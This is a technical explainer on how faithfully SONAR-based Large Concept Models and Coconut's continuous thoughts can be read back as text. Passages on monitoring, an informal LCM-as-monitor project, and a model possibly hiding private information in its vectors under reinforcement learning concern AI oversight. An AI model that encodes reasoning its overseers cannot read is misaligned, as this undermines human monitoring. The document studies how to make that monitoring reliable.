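A SONAR vector can also represent an image or a short video. *Unified Vision–Language Modeling via Concept Space Alignment* (2026) introduces V-SONAR, an encoder that produces such vectors. FAIR's researchers added a small network on top of an existing vision encoder and trained both to minimize the squared distance between the vector for an image or video and the SONAR embedding of its caption. They trained on 12 million captioned images, then 2 million videos with machine-written captions, and finally 200,000 videos with human-checked captions.

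The decoder can then describe a video without further training. On one set of detailed captions, V-SONAR with the newer SONAR decoder scored 39.0 on BLEU, while the best vision-language model in the comparison scored 30.0.

But a good caption doesn't capture everything in the vector. Even after training, the average cosine similarity between a video's vector and the embedding of its caption was only about 0.72, where 1 would mean they point in the same direction. The gap could be error or visual detail that the caption leaves out.

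The researchers tested this by asking the LCM to summarize videos of one to five minutes, cut into short clips. They gave it either the clips' original V-SONAR vectors or vectors made by decoding each original into a caption and encoding that caption again. The original vectors led to better summaries for short, medium and long videos, and the gap widened with length. Although the LCM had never trained on video, it evidently used content that the captions lost or distorted.

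The LCM was also fine-tuned on images and video and evaluated on tasks that come somewhat closer to testing reasoning. Its accuracy on multiple-choice science questions rose from 44.7% to 76.2%, though the best model in the comparison reached 93.1%. On questions that require a justification, its answers were closer to the human-written ones than any other model's. This makes its justifications plausible, but they may not reflect how the model reached its answers.

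The video result is the opposite of what Hwang and colleagues found in mathematics, where going through text helped, probably because the vectors come from different sources. A vision encoder's vectors hold more detail than a caption can, so converting them to text removes useful content. A model that predicts its own next step produces vectors with errors, and converting them to text removes some of those errors. An LCM also predicts its own next step when it writes, but its vectors could also contain content that the decoded text leaves out. Barrault and colleagues measured how far their model's predictions move when they are decoded and re-encoded, but not whether this changes what the model writes next.

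## How accurately does the SONAR decoder return an encoded sentence?

The simplest test of the SONAR decoder is to encode a real sentence, decode the vector and compare the two texts. This shows how well the decoder can do under good conditions, since an embedding predicted by an LCM has its own errors and no original sentence to compare with.

If the decoded sentence differs from the original, either network may be at fault. The encoder may have lost a detail when it compressed the sentence into 1,024 numbers, or the decoder may have failed to recover a detail that is still in the vector. A better decoder can fix decoding mistakes, but it can't reliably recover details that the encoder has lost.

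### What the usual score leaves out

Barrault and colleagues use auto-encoding BLEU, which is the BLEU score of the decoded text with the original sentence as the reference. BLEU compares runs of one to four words:

BLEU = BP × (p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄)^(1/4)

Here p₁ is the share of words in the decoded text that also occur in the original, and p₂, p₃ and p₄ are the corresponding shares for runs of two, three and four consecutive words. BP is a penalty that applies only if the decoded text is shorter than the original. Papers usually multiply the result by 100.

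Researchers designed BLEU to judge translations, and it gives every word the same weight. The table shows how BLEU scores two invented errors in a sentence from the egg problem, with the period counted as a word.

| Decoded sentence | BLEU |
|---|---|
| "Three rows of four eggs make twelve eggs." (the original) | 100 |
| "Three rows of four eggs make ten eggs." | 66 |
| "Three rows of four eggs give twelve eggs." | 60 |

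The sentence with the wrong number scores better because the number comes later than the verb, so changing it breaks up fewer runs of four words.

Rare errors barely lower the BLEU score for a large set of sentences. Suppose a decoder's only error was one wrong number in every 50 sentences. If the sentences were 27 words long, its score would be about 99.8. But if the errors fell at random, a third of 20-sentence solutions would contain a wrong number.

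A lower score is just as hard to interpret. A decoder could score 88 by keeping every fact and changing some of the wording, or by copying most sentences perfectly and garbling the rest. Since SONAR often paraphrases, much of the shortfall probably doesn't affect the meaning. The share of sentences returned exactly is more useful for reading arithmetic. Hwang and colleagues reported this share for their own decoder on mathematical steps.

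### Sentence length and the choice of decoder

To decide how to split text for the LCM, Barrault and colleagues split 10,000 documents, containing about 500,000 sentences, with two different programs, then encoded and decoded every piece. The decoded text scored clearly worse when length was not capped, especially for sentences over 250 characters. With a cap of 200 characters, the program that predicts sentence boundaries from the text did slightly but consistently better than the rule-based one, and the team chose it for the LCM's training data.

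The cap can make decoded text harder to follow. When a sentence is too long, the program cuts it at the next most likely boundary, which may fall between a condition and its consequence. Even if the decoder returned both pieces word for word, neither would contain the complete step.

The choice of decoder makes a much larger difference. The team fine-tuned a new SONAR decoder for English on a sample of the LCM's training data, adding random noise to the embeddings during training. They wanted the decoder to cope better with the LCM's imperfect predictions, but it was also better at decoding clean embeddings of real sentences. The table shows auto-encoding BLEU without added noise, measured on 10,000 random sentences from each collection, or on the whole development set for Flores.

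| Text | Original decoder | Fine-tuned decoder |
|---|---|---|
| Flores (translation test sentences) | 79.5 | 88.0 |
| CNN DailyMail (news) | 75.9 | 87.6 |
| Gutenberg (books) | 70.5 | 85.6 |
| C4 (web pages) | 75.7 | 87.5 |

Both decoders worked from the same encoder's vectors, so the vectors probably held more of the original wording than the old decoder could recover. If so, FAIR could improve readability by improving the decoder, without changing the reasoning model.

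But some of the gain may come from better guessing. The old decoder covers 200 languages and learned from translation data. The new one specializes in English and trained on text much like the test text, so it should better predict how an English news story or novel usually continues. A correct guess raises BLEU as much as a word recovered from the vector. The comparison also changes the language, the training text and the noise at once, so we can't tell how much each contributed.

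### How Barrault and colleagues measure fragility

An embedding can decode well and still be close to a point where the text falls apart. To measure this, Barrault and colleagues define the fragility of a text fragment w with embedding x:

fragility(w) = −E[score(w, w′)]

w′ = decode(denormalize(√(1−α) · normalize(x) + √α · ε))

The calculation works as follows:

1. Normalize the embedding. For each of the 1,024 dimensions, subtract the median and divide by the interquartile range, which is the width of the middle half of that dimension's values. This puts all dimensions on a similar scale.
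2. Pick a noise level α at random between 0 and 1, and draw a vector ε of random numbers from a normal distribution.
3. Mix the two. At α = 0 only the sentence remains, and at α = 1 only the noise. The square roots keep the overall spread of the mixture roughly constant.
4. Undo the normalization and decode the result into a text w′.
5. Score how similar w′ is to w. E stands for the average over many draws of α and ε, and the minus sign makes a higher value mean a more fragile text.

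The team used two versions of the score. One is BLEU, and the other is the cosine similarity between the two texts' embeddings from mGTE, a model unrelated to SONAR. The mGTE version penalizes paraphrase less.

They then sampled 50 million text fragments and decoded each at nine noise levels, from α = 0.1 to α = 0.9. BLEU fell faster than cosine similarity as noise increased, as we would expect if noise destroys the wording before the general topic. Some fragments tolerated noise much better than others, partly because of their length. Without noise, BLEU was only 1–2% lower for long sentences, but with noise both scores dropped faster as sentences got longer. The team concludes that sentences of more than 250 characters can be "extremely challenging" for both SONAR and the LCM.

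Fragility also depends heavily on the decoder. Both scores fell much more slowly with the fine-tuned decoder, which makes its text more dependable but also means that even more vectors decode to the same sentence.

The study is less informative about small errors, because even at its lowest noise level, α = 0.1, the formula gives the noise a weight of 0.32, a third of the sentence's 0.95. A far smaller error might change the number in a sentence about eggs and leave the rest intact, and the study would not detect this.

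Informal tests by users of the released model suggest a similar tolerance for noise. One user added random noise directly to the embeddings and found that the decoded text began to break down when the noise was about half as long as the original vector, or when the cosine similarity to the original fell below about 0.9. The threshold varied a lot between texts. The user tried only a few examples and didn't normalize the vectors first, so the noise levels don't correspond to those in the formula.

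### Why numbers, links and code are at risk

Barrault and colleagues examined the most fragile 5% of embeddings, about 2.5 million. These typically came from hyperlinks, references, unique identifiers, numerical entries and text that switches between languages. The team suspects that SONAR wasn't trained on such text or that its tokenizer, which splits text into pieces for the encoder, handles it badly. Short but complex technical phrases can also be more fragile than everyday phrases of the same length.

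If noise blurs one word in an ordinary sentence like "the cat sat on the mat", the decoder can usually fill it in from the other words. This doesn't work for details that the context doesn't determine, such as whether an invoice number ends in 4 or 7, the year and page number in a citation, or the variable names and the difference between "<" and "<=" in a line of code.

Arithmetic is a special case because the rest of an equation determines a number that is unclear in the embedding, and the decoder may fill it in. But the decoder could also turn an encoded mistake such as "12 − 5 = 8" into a correct equation, which would hide the model's error from the reader.

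Part of SONAR's training rewards the decoder for restoring damaged sentences, which encourages it to correct mistakes in the original sentence. The standard tests wouldn't reveal this problem, because most sentences in news stories and books are already well formed. A better test would encode several thousand wrong equations and count how many the decoder returns with the same mistake.

*Investigating internal representations of correctness*, an informal project done in about four days at a research bootcamp, trained probes on SONAR embeddings to tell correct text from incorrect text. The probes reached 96% accuracy on whether code was valid and 93% on grammar, but only 76% on arithmetic, which covered only addition. They could not detect whether chess moves made sense. The authors suggest that valid structures are easier to compress, whether or not they are meaningful. If so, the embedding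 of a malformed line of code contains a fairly clear sign that something is wrong, while the embedding of a false sum looks much like that of a true one. These results are only a hint about the decoder's accuracy, because they don't show what it would write.

The fragility ranking may partly reflect how BLEU scores short text. A link may count as only a word or two, so one wrong character can bring its score close to zero, while a long sentence with one wrong word keeps most of its score. The ranking also describes only how text decodes from noisy embeddings, so a sentence full of numbers may be among the most fragile and still come back perfectly when its embedding is clean.

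Informal trials suggest that SONAR can get nearly every word of a passage right and still reverse its meaning. In one user's trial, SONAR returned a sentence about embedding sizes with both numbers, 1,024 and 1,536, intact, while another model that compresses text into a single vector changed them to 1,025 and 536. But when the same user tried a passage explaining that SONAR can encode French and decode it into English, the output had the model decoding into French and encoding into English, an error that checking the numbers would not catch.

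Fragility could also affect what an LCM learns. Barrault and colleagues suggest using it to filter hard examples out of the training data, and they tried a milder version in which fragile sentences counted for less in the training loss. The model then distinguished the true next sentence from others slightly better. On web text, the share of alternatives that lay further from its prediction than the true sentence did rose from 75.4% to 76.5%. But the average distance between the prediction and the true sentence increased, and the team kept equal weights for its later models. Giving fragile sentences less weight would be a risky way to get cleaner data for a model meant to do mathematics or programming, because those are the sentences it most needs to get right.

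### Can software detect a bad decoding?

*Forewarned Is Forearmed* (Allesiardo, Caubrière and Vielzeuf, 2026) examines when SONAR embeddings decode incorrectly. The researchers showed that certain dimensions are sensitive to perturbations and can warn of a faulty decoding. They also built a detector, which they describe as accurate, based on the consistency between successive rounds of encoding and decoding. Finally, they tried to repair bad embeddings by changing the sensitive dimensions.

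The egg problem shows how such a consistency check could work. Suppose the encoder turns "Three rows of four eggs make twelve eggs" into a vector, and the decoder returns "ten eggs". The software encodes that output to get a second vector. If SONAR represents twelve and ten differently enough, the second vector will be noticeably far from the first, and the software can flag the error without the original sentence. This would be most useful for predicted embeddings, which have no original sentence.

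However, the check can miss errors when the encoder loses details. If the encoder had placed the "twelve" and "ten" sentences at almost the same point, the second vector would have been close to the first, and the check would have missed the wrong number. Agreement between the two vectors therefore shows that the decoded text fits the original vector, but not that the vector kept everything in the sentence.

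*SPARTA* (2025), which uses SONAR to generate paraphrases that test image-segmentation models, also found that some dimensions matter far more than others. Across 790 texts, dimension 654 had a correlation of −0.956 with the number of tokens, compared with an average absolute correlation of 0.20 for 100 randomly chosen dimensions. The paper gives the embedding size as 768 rather than the usual 1,024, so dimension 654 may not have the same role in the version that the LCM uses.

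*The Semantic Bottleneck* (2026), which tries to reconstruct sentences from brain recordings, reports a similar pattern in a two-dimensional plot of SONAR embeddings. Sentences of different lengths fell in separate regions, while the embeddings of another model, ADA, depended less on length.

The fragility formula adds equally strong noise to every dimension, but a real error could be concentrated in a few. A small error in a dimension that encodes length might lead the decoder to drop or add a clause, even if the rest of the vector were exact. It would be hard to tell which kind of error had occurred from the distance between two vectors alone.

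A fluent sentence doesn't show that the vector is sound either. Kersting, Castelli and colleagues (2026), in *Text Corpora as Concept Fields*, averaged the SONAR embeddings of pairs of texts in which one was a more intense version of the other. The decoder turned the averages into coherent sentences of intermediate strength. They present this as a plausibility check with a handful of examples, not a measured success rate. It suggests that the space between two closely related sentences is usable, and that the decoder can write a sensible sentence for a vector that didn't come from encoding text.

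Larger changes to an embedding work less well. In another informal trial, a user took the embedding of a sentence defining a king, added the one for "bachelorette" and subtracted the one for "bachelor", hoping to get a queen. The output was "A kingwoman is a male monarch." That error is obvious, but when an average of two embeddings decodes to a coherent sentence, a reader can't tell from the text that the vector lies between two real sentences.

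### What Omnilingual SONAR improves

For Omnilingual SONAR, Janeiro and colleagues built a new encoder and decoder from the language model Llama-3.2-1B. Each embedding still has 1,024 numbers but seems to hold nearly all of the text.

The best evidence comes from Spectrum, a separate model that takes a document as a series of SONAR embeddings and writes text word by word. A version trained to reproduce whole documents scored 99.71 auto-encoding BLEU on 100 documents averaging 6,725 characters. About one word in a thousand failed to match, or roughly one per document.

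This score isn't comparable to the 88 that the fine-tuned SONAR decoder scored on Flores, because Spectrum is a much larger model, with 9.5 billion parameters, and has access to all of a document's embeddings at once. If one vector is vague about a name, Spectrum can take the name from another sentence. The test shows that very little information is lost from a document as a whole, but a reader who decodes a single reasoning step can't use other sentences to fill in missing details.

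For single sentences, Janeiro and colleagues test the decoder on translation into English, and the improvement is smaller. Averaged across the 200 languages of the Flores test, chrF++, which measures overlap in characters and words, rose from 52.9 for SONAR to 55.4. xCOMET, a learned measure of translation quality, rose from 0.817 to 0.878. These averages include many languages with little training data, so they don't measure how much better the new decoder is at returning an English sentence.

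The change to the encoder's training is the one most likely to help with numbers. The researchers had a language model write near-copies of each sentence with one important detail altered. For a sentence about "a special mission unit", the altered versions include one with "12 special mission units" and one with "not" added. Training then pushes the embeddings of these near-copies away from the original sentence's embedding. The original SONAR had no such objective, and Janeiro and colleagues describe its space as "more collapsed", meaning different sentences lie closer together.

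The effect shows up when the encoder has to match sentences to their English translations among near-identical decoys. SONAR fails on 15.3% of sentences and Omnilingual SONAR on 6.1%. In smaller experiments, most of the improvement came from training with a decoder, which cut the error rate from 16.2% to 9.0%. Adding the altered copies lowered it to 7.1%. Having to reproduce the text evidently forces the encoder to keep details it could otherwise discard. Greater distance between similar sentences should also make the embeddings less fragile, since it takes a larger error to turn one into the other, but the matching test doesn't measure that directly.

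Omnilingual SONAR also covers code and mathematical expressions, which were among the original SONAR's weak points. On a test of matching snippets that do the same thing in different programming languages, its error rate is 16.6%, compared with 26.9% for the original. The test doesn't measure whether the decoder can return the code.

Judging by its training data, the SONAR decoder may return a description of code or a formula rather than the original. To bring code into the same space as ordinary language, the researchers paired each snippet or formula with a one-sentence description written by a language model, and the decoder was trained to produce that description. For instance, the formula Ψ ∈ L²(W) is paired with an explanation that Ψ is a square-integrable function on the set W.

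A sentence describing a short formula may even be easier to read than the formula itself. "Twelve minus five equals seven" loses nothing. But a sentence describing a line of code can leave out a default value or the order of two conditions. To avoid such omissions, one of the paper's examples takes 30 words to describe a single "if" statement with two conditions. A person looking for a bug could miss it if the description left out the relevant detail.

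## Can the decoded text be trusted when the model produced the embedding?

When an LCM generates text, the decoder receives embeddings that the model predicted, so there is no original sentence to compare the decoded text with. A test document does have a true next sentence, but it is only one of many reasonable continuations, so a good prediction can be far from it.

### Predictions that match no sentence

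Barrault and colleagues describe real sentences in SONAR's space as "a cloud of points rather than a real continuous distribution", and an LCM's predictions will usually fall between those points. The decoder turns any vector it receives into a sentence by picking one likely token after another, and it has no way to signal that a vector matches nothing.

The same problem arises in decoding speech from brain recordings, where the embeddings are also predictions. *The Semantic Bottleneck* therefore sets two requirements for an embedding space. Encoding and decoding must preserve real sentences, and vectors near the right one must decode to text with a similar meaning. The accuracy figures for real sentences measure only the first requirement.

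An informal experiment with SONAR shows how decoding can hide an error. The experimenter took the embedding of "dog a bit dog b" and tried to replace "bit" with "apple" by adding the difference between two other embeddings. The same method had replaced "dog" with "cat", but this time the decoder returned "dog a likes dog b". The edit should have put a noun where English needs a verb, and the decoder produced a verb that appeared in none of the inputs. Someone who saw only the output would have no reason to suspect a problem.

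But text from predicted embeddings often looks wrong. Barrault and colleagues used a classifier to estimate the probability that each sentence was acceptable English. In news summaries, the 7-billion-parameter LCM averaged 0.767, compared with 0.973 for Llama-3.1-8B and 0.850 for the human-written references. When the models expanded such summaries into longer texts, the LCM scored 0.474 and Llama scored 0.844.

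Dragunov and colleagues found a larger gap when they trained small LCMs on simple stories using Meta's code. GPT-4o rated grammar at 3.9 for the diffusion version, 2.1 for the version trained on squared error, and 9.1 for an ordinary model of about the same size.

Errors that change a name or a number but leave the grammar intact are more dangerous than broken grammar, because readers are less likely to notice them. Barrault and colleagues expect these errors too, and write that the factuality of fragile sentences "may easily be compromised".

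### Averages of several continuations

A model trained with squared error can lower its loss by predicting vectors that lie between sentence embeddings. If two continuations are equally likely, the midpoint of their embeddings has a lower expected squared error than either embedding.

Kersting and colleagues give an example of such a midpoint, between one sentence saying that a restaurant's food was terrible and its service slow and another saying that the food was excellent and the service prompt. It decoded to "The food in this restaurant is excellent and the service is slow," a clear, fluent opinion that neither sentence expressed. If an LCM had predicted that vector because a good review and a bad one were both plausible, the reader would see a mixed review and no sign of the uncertainty.

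Barrault and colleagues compared five LCM variants with about 1.6 billion parameters each. Base-LCM minimizes squared error and predicts each embedding in one pass. One-Tower uses diffusion with one network, and Two-Tower uses diffusion with two. The quantized variants, Quant-LCM-c and Quant-LCM-d, build each embedding from a fixed set of vectors.

The first three columns of figures in the table come from ROC-stories, a collection of five-sentence stories. The models received the true beginning of each story and predicted the next embedding.

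| Variant | Distance to true next sentence | Distance after round trip | Mutual information | Coherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base-LCM | 0.177 | 0.237 | 0.062 | 0.482 |
| One-Tower | 0.236 | 0.236 | 0.977 | 0.968 |
| Two-Tower | 0.233 | 0.231 | 1.137 | 0.938 |
| Quant-LCM-c | 0.236 | 0.237 | 0.610 | 0.847 |
| Quant-LCM-d | 0.240 | 0.246 | 0.682 | 0.704 |

The mutual information score measures how much better GPT-2, a small language model, predicts the decoded sentence when given up to ten preceding sentences. A score near zero means the decoded sentence is about as unrelated to them as a sentence from another document. The coherence score, from 0 to 1, comes from a separate test in which the fine-tuned models wrote whole stories. An ordinary model of similar size scored 0.984.

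The Base-LCM comes closest to the true sentence, yet its text has almost no connection with the story so far. On web pages and books its mutual information was even negative, so seeing the context made its sentences harder to predict. The team's explanation is averaging, and a short calculation supports it. Suppose the plausible next sentences have embeddings scattered around a mean μ. If x is the true one and x′ is another picked at random, then

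E‖x − x′‖² = 2 · E‖x − μ‖²

A perfect model that picked one plausible sentence would therefore be about √2, or 1.41, times as far from the truth as a perfect model that averaged the plausible sentences. The Two-Tower model's distance was between 1.29 and 1.34 times the Base-LCM's on all four text collections. This is roughly what we should expect from a model that picks one sentence, and doesn't suggest that its predictions are worse.

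The mutual information score is also flawed because repeating the context raises it. On ROC-stories, the Two-Tower model's predictions were about twice as similar to their closest earlier sentence as the true next sentences were. But the coherence scores rank the variants in nearly the same order as the mutual information score does, so repetition probably doesn't explain the whole gap.

### Where the quantized variants fall

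Quantization seems like a natural remedy because text is discrete. The team built 64 lists of 8,192 vectors each. The model picks one vector from the first list as a rough approximation, then one from each later list to correct the remaining error. The sum of these vectors is the sentence embedding.

This also leaves much less room for content that the reader can't see. A choice among 8,192 entries carries 13 bits, so 64 choices carry at most 832 bits, compared with 16,384 for an ordinary stored embedding.

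But quantization made real sentences harder to recover. With all 64 lists and the standard decoder, the BLEU score was only about 70% of its usual value, and the team had to fine-tune a decoder to recover some of the loss. Most combinations of entries match no sentence, so a prediction can still land between real ones. Both variants scored between the Base-LCM and the diffusion models in mutual information and coherence. Barrault and colleagues suspect that the method's results suffered because SONAR's space had not been trained for quantization.

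*NCP-ArchPreview Technical Report* describes a newer model that learns its list of vectors during training, which avoids that mismatch. However, the model averages the entries in each part of its list, weighted by their predicted probabilities, and feeds the result back as input. The report presents this as protection against a "freely drifting continuous target", and it does confine the predictions to combinations of learned entries. But it also allows blends of several possibilities, which choosing one entry from each part would rule out.

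### What the round-trip distance leaves open

Barrault and colleagues suspected that the decoder might move an unusual prediction to the nearest plausible sentence. To detect this, they measured two distances:

ℓ2 = ‖x̂ − x‖

ℓ2-r = ‖encode(decode(x̂)) − x‖

Here x̂ is the predicted embedding and x is the embedding of the true next sentence. The second distance uses the round trip, in which SONAR decodes the prediction and encodes the resulting text. The team reasons that the two distances should differ more when the predictions are more unusual. The Base-LCM's distance rose from 0.177 to 0.237 after the round trip, while the Two-Tower model's hardly changed, from 0.233 to 0.231.

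It's tempting to conclude that the Two-Tower model's text represents its vectors accurately, but the figures don't show this, because both distances run to the true sentence. Two towns that are each 230 kilometers from Paris may be neighbors, or they may be 460 kilometers apart. For a reader, the relevant distance is the one between the predicted vector and the encoding of its own decoded text:

d = ‖x̂ − encode(decode(x̂))‖

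The published averages show only that d is at least the difference between ℓ2 and ℓ2-r and at most their sum. On ROC-stories, this puts the average d between 0.060 and 0.414 for the Base-LCM and between 0.002 and 0.464 for the Two-Tower model. Decoding therefore moves the Base-LCM's vectors, and it may also move the Two-Tower model's vectors by much more than the 0.002 minimum.

No published study appears to report d for an LCM, even though computing ℓ2-r requires both vectors needed for d. The measurement is practical, since the detector that flags faulty SONAR decodings relies on a similar consistency check.

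Another of the team's experiments suggests that d can be substantial even when the text looks fine. It compared Two-Tower models trained with different noise schedules, which determine how often the model trains at each noise level. On web text, the default schedule gave an average distance to the true sentence of 0.265 before the round trip and 0.261 after it. The widest schedule gave 0.307 and 0.265, so d must have averaged at least 0.042, about a seventh of the distance before the round trip. Yet the mutual information was slightly higher than with the default schedule (1.154 against 1.134), and the model was better at distinguishing the true next sentence from others (80.3% against 75.4%), so neither score showed that the text had moved away from the vectors.

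A small d would be reassuring but not conclusive, because vectors that are close together can still differ in content. *Semantic Step Prediction* (2026) tested this with the hidden states of ordinary language models at the ends of reasoning steps. For a frozen model, the predicted state's nearest neighbor was the correct step 70.2% of the time, but the predicted and actual states produced the same next token through the language-model head only 19.1% of the time. SONAR has a different decoder and different vectors, but an error of a given length could likewise be harmless in one direction and change a number in another.

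### The drawback of a more tolerant decoder

FAIR's noise-trained decoder produces better text from imperfect embeddings, but it also decodes more vectors to the same sentence. Some of those vectors used to produce garbled text, so the reader could at least see that something was wrong.

Kersting and colleagues interpolated in four equal steps from "I like to run in the park" to "I like to walk in the library", and found that different vectors can decode to the same sentence. The first two vectors decoded to the first sentence, the midpoint to "I like to walk in the park", and the last two to the second sentence. A reader would therefore see only three different sentences, although an LCM would receive five different inputs.

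The tolerant decoder is clearly better for someone who only wants a readable summary. When monitoring the model's reasoning, it would make sense to keep the old decoder too and compare the two outputs, because a disagreement may mean the vector is far from any real sentence. Nobody seems to have tested this comparison on predicted embeddings, and two decoders trained in similar ways could make the same mistakes.

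### Information in the vector but not in the text

The language of the original sentence is the clearest example of information that the decoded text omits. In an informal experiment, researchers encoded about 300 English sentences and their Spanish translations. A sentence and its translation were always closer to each other than two unrelated sentences were, but a plot of the embeddings showed a clear divide between the languages.

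The difference was also nearly the same for every pair. Adding the average difference to an English embedding made it almost identical to the Spanish one without changing the decoded text. The embedding therefore contained the sentence's original language, which a reader could not recover from the output. That information is fairly innocuous, but the experiment shows that SONAR embeddings can hold information that the decoded text doesn't reveal. The sample was small, and a language model had written the sentences.

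It is less clear whether the embedding holds information about correctness that the text lacks. The bootcamp project's probes could often identify true sums and grammatical sentences, and the direction that separated grammatical from scrambled English also worked in other languages. The embedding therefore seems to hold something more general than particular English phrases. But a reader can check a sum or a sentence's grammar from the text, so the embedding might make the result easier for an LCM to use without containing anything the words don't imply.

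*Predictive Latents for Autoregressive Language Models* (2026) argues more generally that when a model feeds vectors back to itself, we need to measure errors in the vectors as well as in the words. Some changes to a hidden state have no effect on the probabilities that the output layer computes, so a model can predict every word correctly while its hidden state drifts in these ways. That drift may matter once the model runs on its own vectors. The English-to-Spanish shift is this kind of change, although the SONAR decoder isn't a simple matrix like the output layer.

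The training method is unlikely to teach an LCM to use this spare room to pass information to itself. During training, the model predicts each sentence from the embeddings of the real sentences before it, not from its own earlier predictions. If it added private information to a predicted vector, no later step would read it, and the error would rise. Reinforcement learning on complete solutions could change this, because the model would then run on its own vectors and be rewarded for whatever helped it reach the answer.

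For the published LCMs, accidental differences between the embedding and its decoded text are the more realistic concern. A predicted embedding may fall halfway between two sentences, and the next step receives that ambiguous embedding while the reader sees one definite statement.

### An LCM as a monitor for another model

One informal project tried to use the Base-LCM to monitor other language models by predicting the meaning of a model's next paragraphs and stepping in if they were likely to be harmful. The researchers had Llama-3.2-3B respond to a million prompts, encoded each prompt and up to 19 paragraphs of the response with SONAR, and trained several models to predict the paragraphs' embeddings.

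The best version reached an average cosine similarity of 0.54 with the true paragraphs. A version 48 times smaller reached 0.53, so size made little difference. One of the better decoded predictions was a plausible passage about mapping species, while one of the worse ones repeated variations of "Climate change is changing the way we live in the planet."

As a comparison, the researchers had Llama-3.2-3B, which had written the original texts, write its responses again with some randomness. These new responses generally scored lower than the Base-LCM's predictions, although Llama scored higher on the first paragraph (0.91 against 0.78). The Base-LCM may have scored higher partly because it minimizes squared error, and a blurred average of likely paragraphs can be closer to the original than a well-written alternative is. The test also compared paragraphs by position, so a response that made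 the same points in a different order scored lower.

The project didn't test whether the predictions could identify harmful text. A similarity of about 0.5 might be enough to notice that a response is heading towards a dangerous topic, but it seems far too low to catch a wrong step in an argument, especially as SONAR already struggles with paragraph-length text.

### Do later sentences depend on the text?

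Even if the decoded text closely matches its vector, the model may reach its answer some other way. Hwang and colleagues give an example from their sentence-predicting version of GPT-2 Large, which passed its vectors on directly. The model was asked why a hungry person would go fishing, and the options included "have fun" and "catching fish". The third decoded step was "Fishing is a recreational activity that people engage in for fun." The fourth also described fishing as a recreational activity, but the model answered "catching fish".

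Someone reading these steps would have expected "have fun". The better reason appeared only when the researchers decoded hidden states from inside the network between the third and fourth steps: "The act of catching fish provides a direct source of food." In another example, about hair loss, the decoded steps did point to the model's answer, which was wrong. We can't tell from two examples how common either case is.

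A direct test would replace a predicted embedding with the encoding of its decoded text, then let the model continue. Suppose an LCM has predicted the fourth sentence of a solution. The experimenter would compare two versions of the fifth, where f stands for the model:

original: x̂₅ = f(x₁, x₂, x₃, x̂₄)

substituted: x̂₅′ = f(x₁, x₂, x₃, encode(decode(x̂₄)))

The reader sees nearly the same fourth sentence in both cases. If the later sentences also stay the same, the decoded text contained whatever the model used from the vector. The diffusion process is random, so both runs would need the same random numbers, or the experimenter would have to repeat each run many times and compare how the results vary.

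A change in the later sentences would be harder to interpret, because the decoded text may have left out something useful or the round trip may have removed an error. To tell these apart, the experimenter could check whether the later steps got better or worse. They could also move x̂₄ the same distance in random directions, to see whether the model reacts to any change of that size. If nothing changes, the model may have ignored the fourth sentence, so the experimenter should also run a test that changes the meaning, such as replacing "twelve eggs" with "fifteen eggs".

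No published study appears to have run this test on an LCM's own predictions. Barrault and colleagues encoded the decoded text only to measure its distance from the true sentence, and didn't feed the result back into the model. Meta released the training code but no trained LCM, so outside researchers have to train their own to run the test. FAIR made the same substitution for video inputs, and the original vectors led to better summaries than the encoded captions. However, those vectors came from a vision encoder.

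In the nearest equivalent, a comparison by Hwang and colleagues, sending each step through text raised accuracy in mathematics by 9 to 11 percentage points in two of their four setups and made little difference in the other two. When they added random noise to the embeddings, accuracy fell faster in mathematics than on commonsense questions, but on both it fell less when the steps went through text. This suggests that converting noisy embeddings to text and back can remove errors.

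But the reported scores measure overall accuracy, which can hide many changes in individual answers. On the 611 commonsense questions, one setup's scores with and without text differed by only one percentage point, a net difference of about six correct answers. The two methods may still have given different answers to far more questions.

*Continuous Autoregressive Language Models* (2025) makes a related comparison on a smaller scale, using models that predict one vector for every four tokens. On a score where higher is better, models scored 4.70 when the input for the next step was the decoded tokens, 3.25 when it was the vector alone, and 4.40 when it was both. Adding the vector to the text made the model slightly worse, and the final design feeds back only the text. Because the researchers trained a separate model for each kind of input, the comparison shows which input is easier to learn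 from, but not whether a model that already runs on vectors uses something that its text omits.

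## What did Coconut's authors read in its continuous thoughts?

Unlike an LCM, Coconut has no decoder for its vectors, so Hao and colleagues had to use parts of the model that had learned to handle ordinary text to turn its continuous thoughts into words. They tried this in two ways in 2024 experiments on GPT-2, a 2019 model with 124 million parameters.

### How a hidden state becomes the next input

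Coconut's latent phase opens with a marker after the question, at position i. From there on, the last hidden state at each position takes the place of the next word's embedding, so by position t the network has received

e(x₁), …, e(x_i), h_i, h_(i+1), …, h_(t−1)

where e(x) is the embedding of token x and h_i is the last hidden state at the marker. The vectors fit because hidden states and embeddings have the same length, 768 numbers in this GPT-2, and a final normalization layer keeps them from growing too large.

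Each thought depends on the one before it, so a model with six thoughts makes seven passes before it writes the first word of its answer. GPT-2 has 12 layers, so the seven passes form a chain of 84 layers.

The team considered training a classifier to decide when the model should stop thinking, but a fixed number of thoughts worked about as well.

### Why the training produces no readout

Training starts with full written solutions and removes their steps in stages, from the beginning. With two thoughts per step, the egg problem would look like this:

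| Stage | Between question and answer | Text that counts in the loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 × 4 = 12, 12 − 5 = 7 | 3 × 4 = 12, 12 − 5 = 7, answer 7 |
| 1 | Two thoughts, 12 − 5 = 7 | 12 − 5 = 7, answer 7 |
| 2 | Four thoughts | Answer 7 |

If T is the set of text tokens left after the thoughts, the loss is

L = −(1/|T|) · Σ_(t in T) log p(x_t | question, thoughts, text since the thoughts)

Masking the loss on the thoughts means that the sum skips them, so L does not depend on the words the head would assign to a thought. Cui, Dai and colleagues (2026) call this weak supervision in *How Do Latent Reasoning Methods Perform Under Weak and Strong Supervision?*, because training shapes the thoughts only through their effect on later text.

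In stage 1, for example, the model has to write "12 − 5 = 7" after two thoughts. It could store 12 in a thought, store 7, or store almost nothing and multiply 3 by 4 while writing, since it still has access to the question. If it stores 12, it can use any encoding that the later computation can handle. All of these solutions can reach the same loss, so we can't tell from a low loss which one the model has learned.

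Hao and colleagues explicitly say that Coconut's training objective is not to compress the removed steps into a hidden state. They see this as an advantage, because the model may find better representations than human language offers. *Capabilities and Fundamental Limits of Latent Chain-of-Thought* (2026) nevertheless describes each stage as learning this compression. If that were the objective, we could expect to find the steps in the hidden state.

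An extra loss term could have given the thoughts a defined meaning. *Final Checkpoints Are Not Enough* (2026) tests a version of Coconut with such a term, in which the label for each thought position is the first token of the concept that the removed reasoning step leads to.

In longer problems, some steps don't even have corresponding thoughts. On GSM8k, a collection of school mathematics problems, the team replaced the first three steps with two thoughts each, then deleted the remaining steps without adding more thoughts. One problem in the paper, about the yearly cost of cutting grass, has a four-step solution, so its last step has no thoughts of its own.

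### Words from the language-model head

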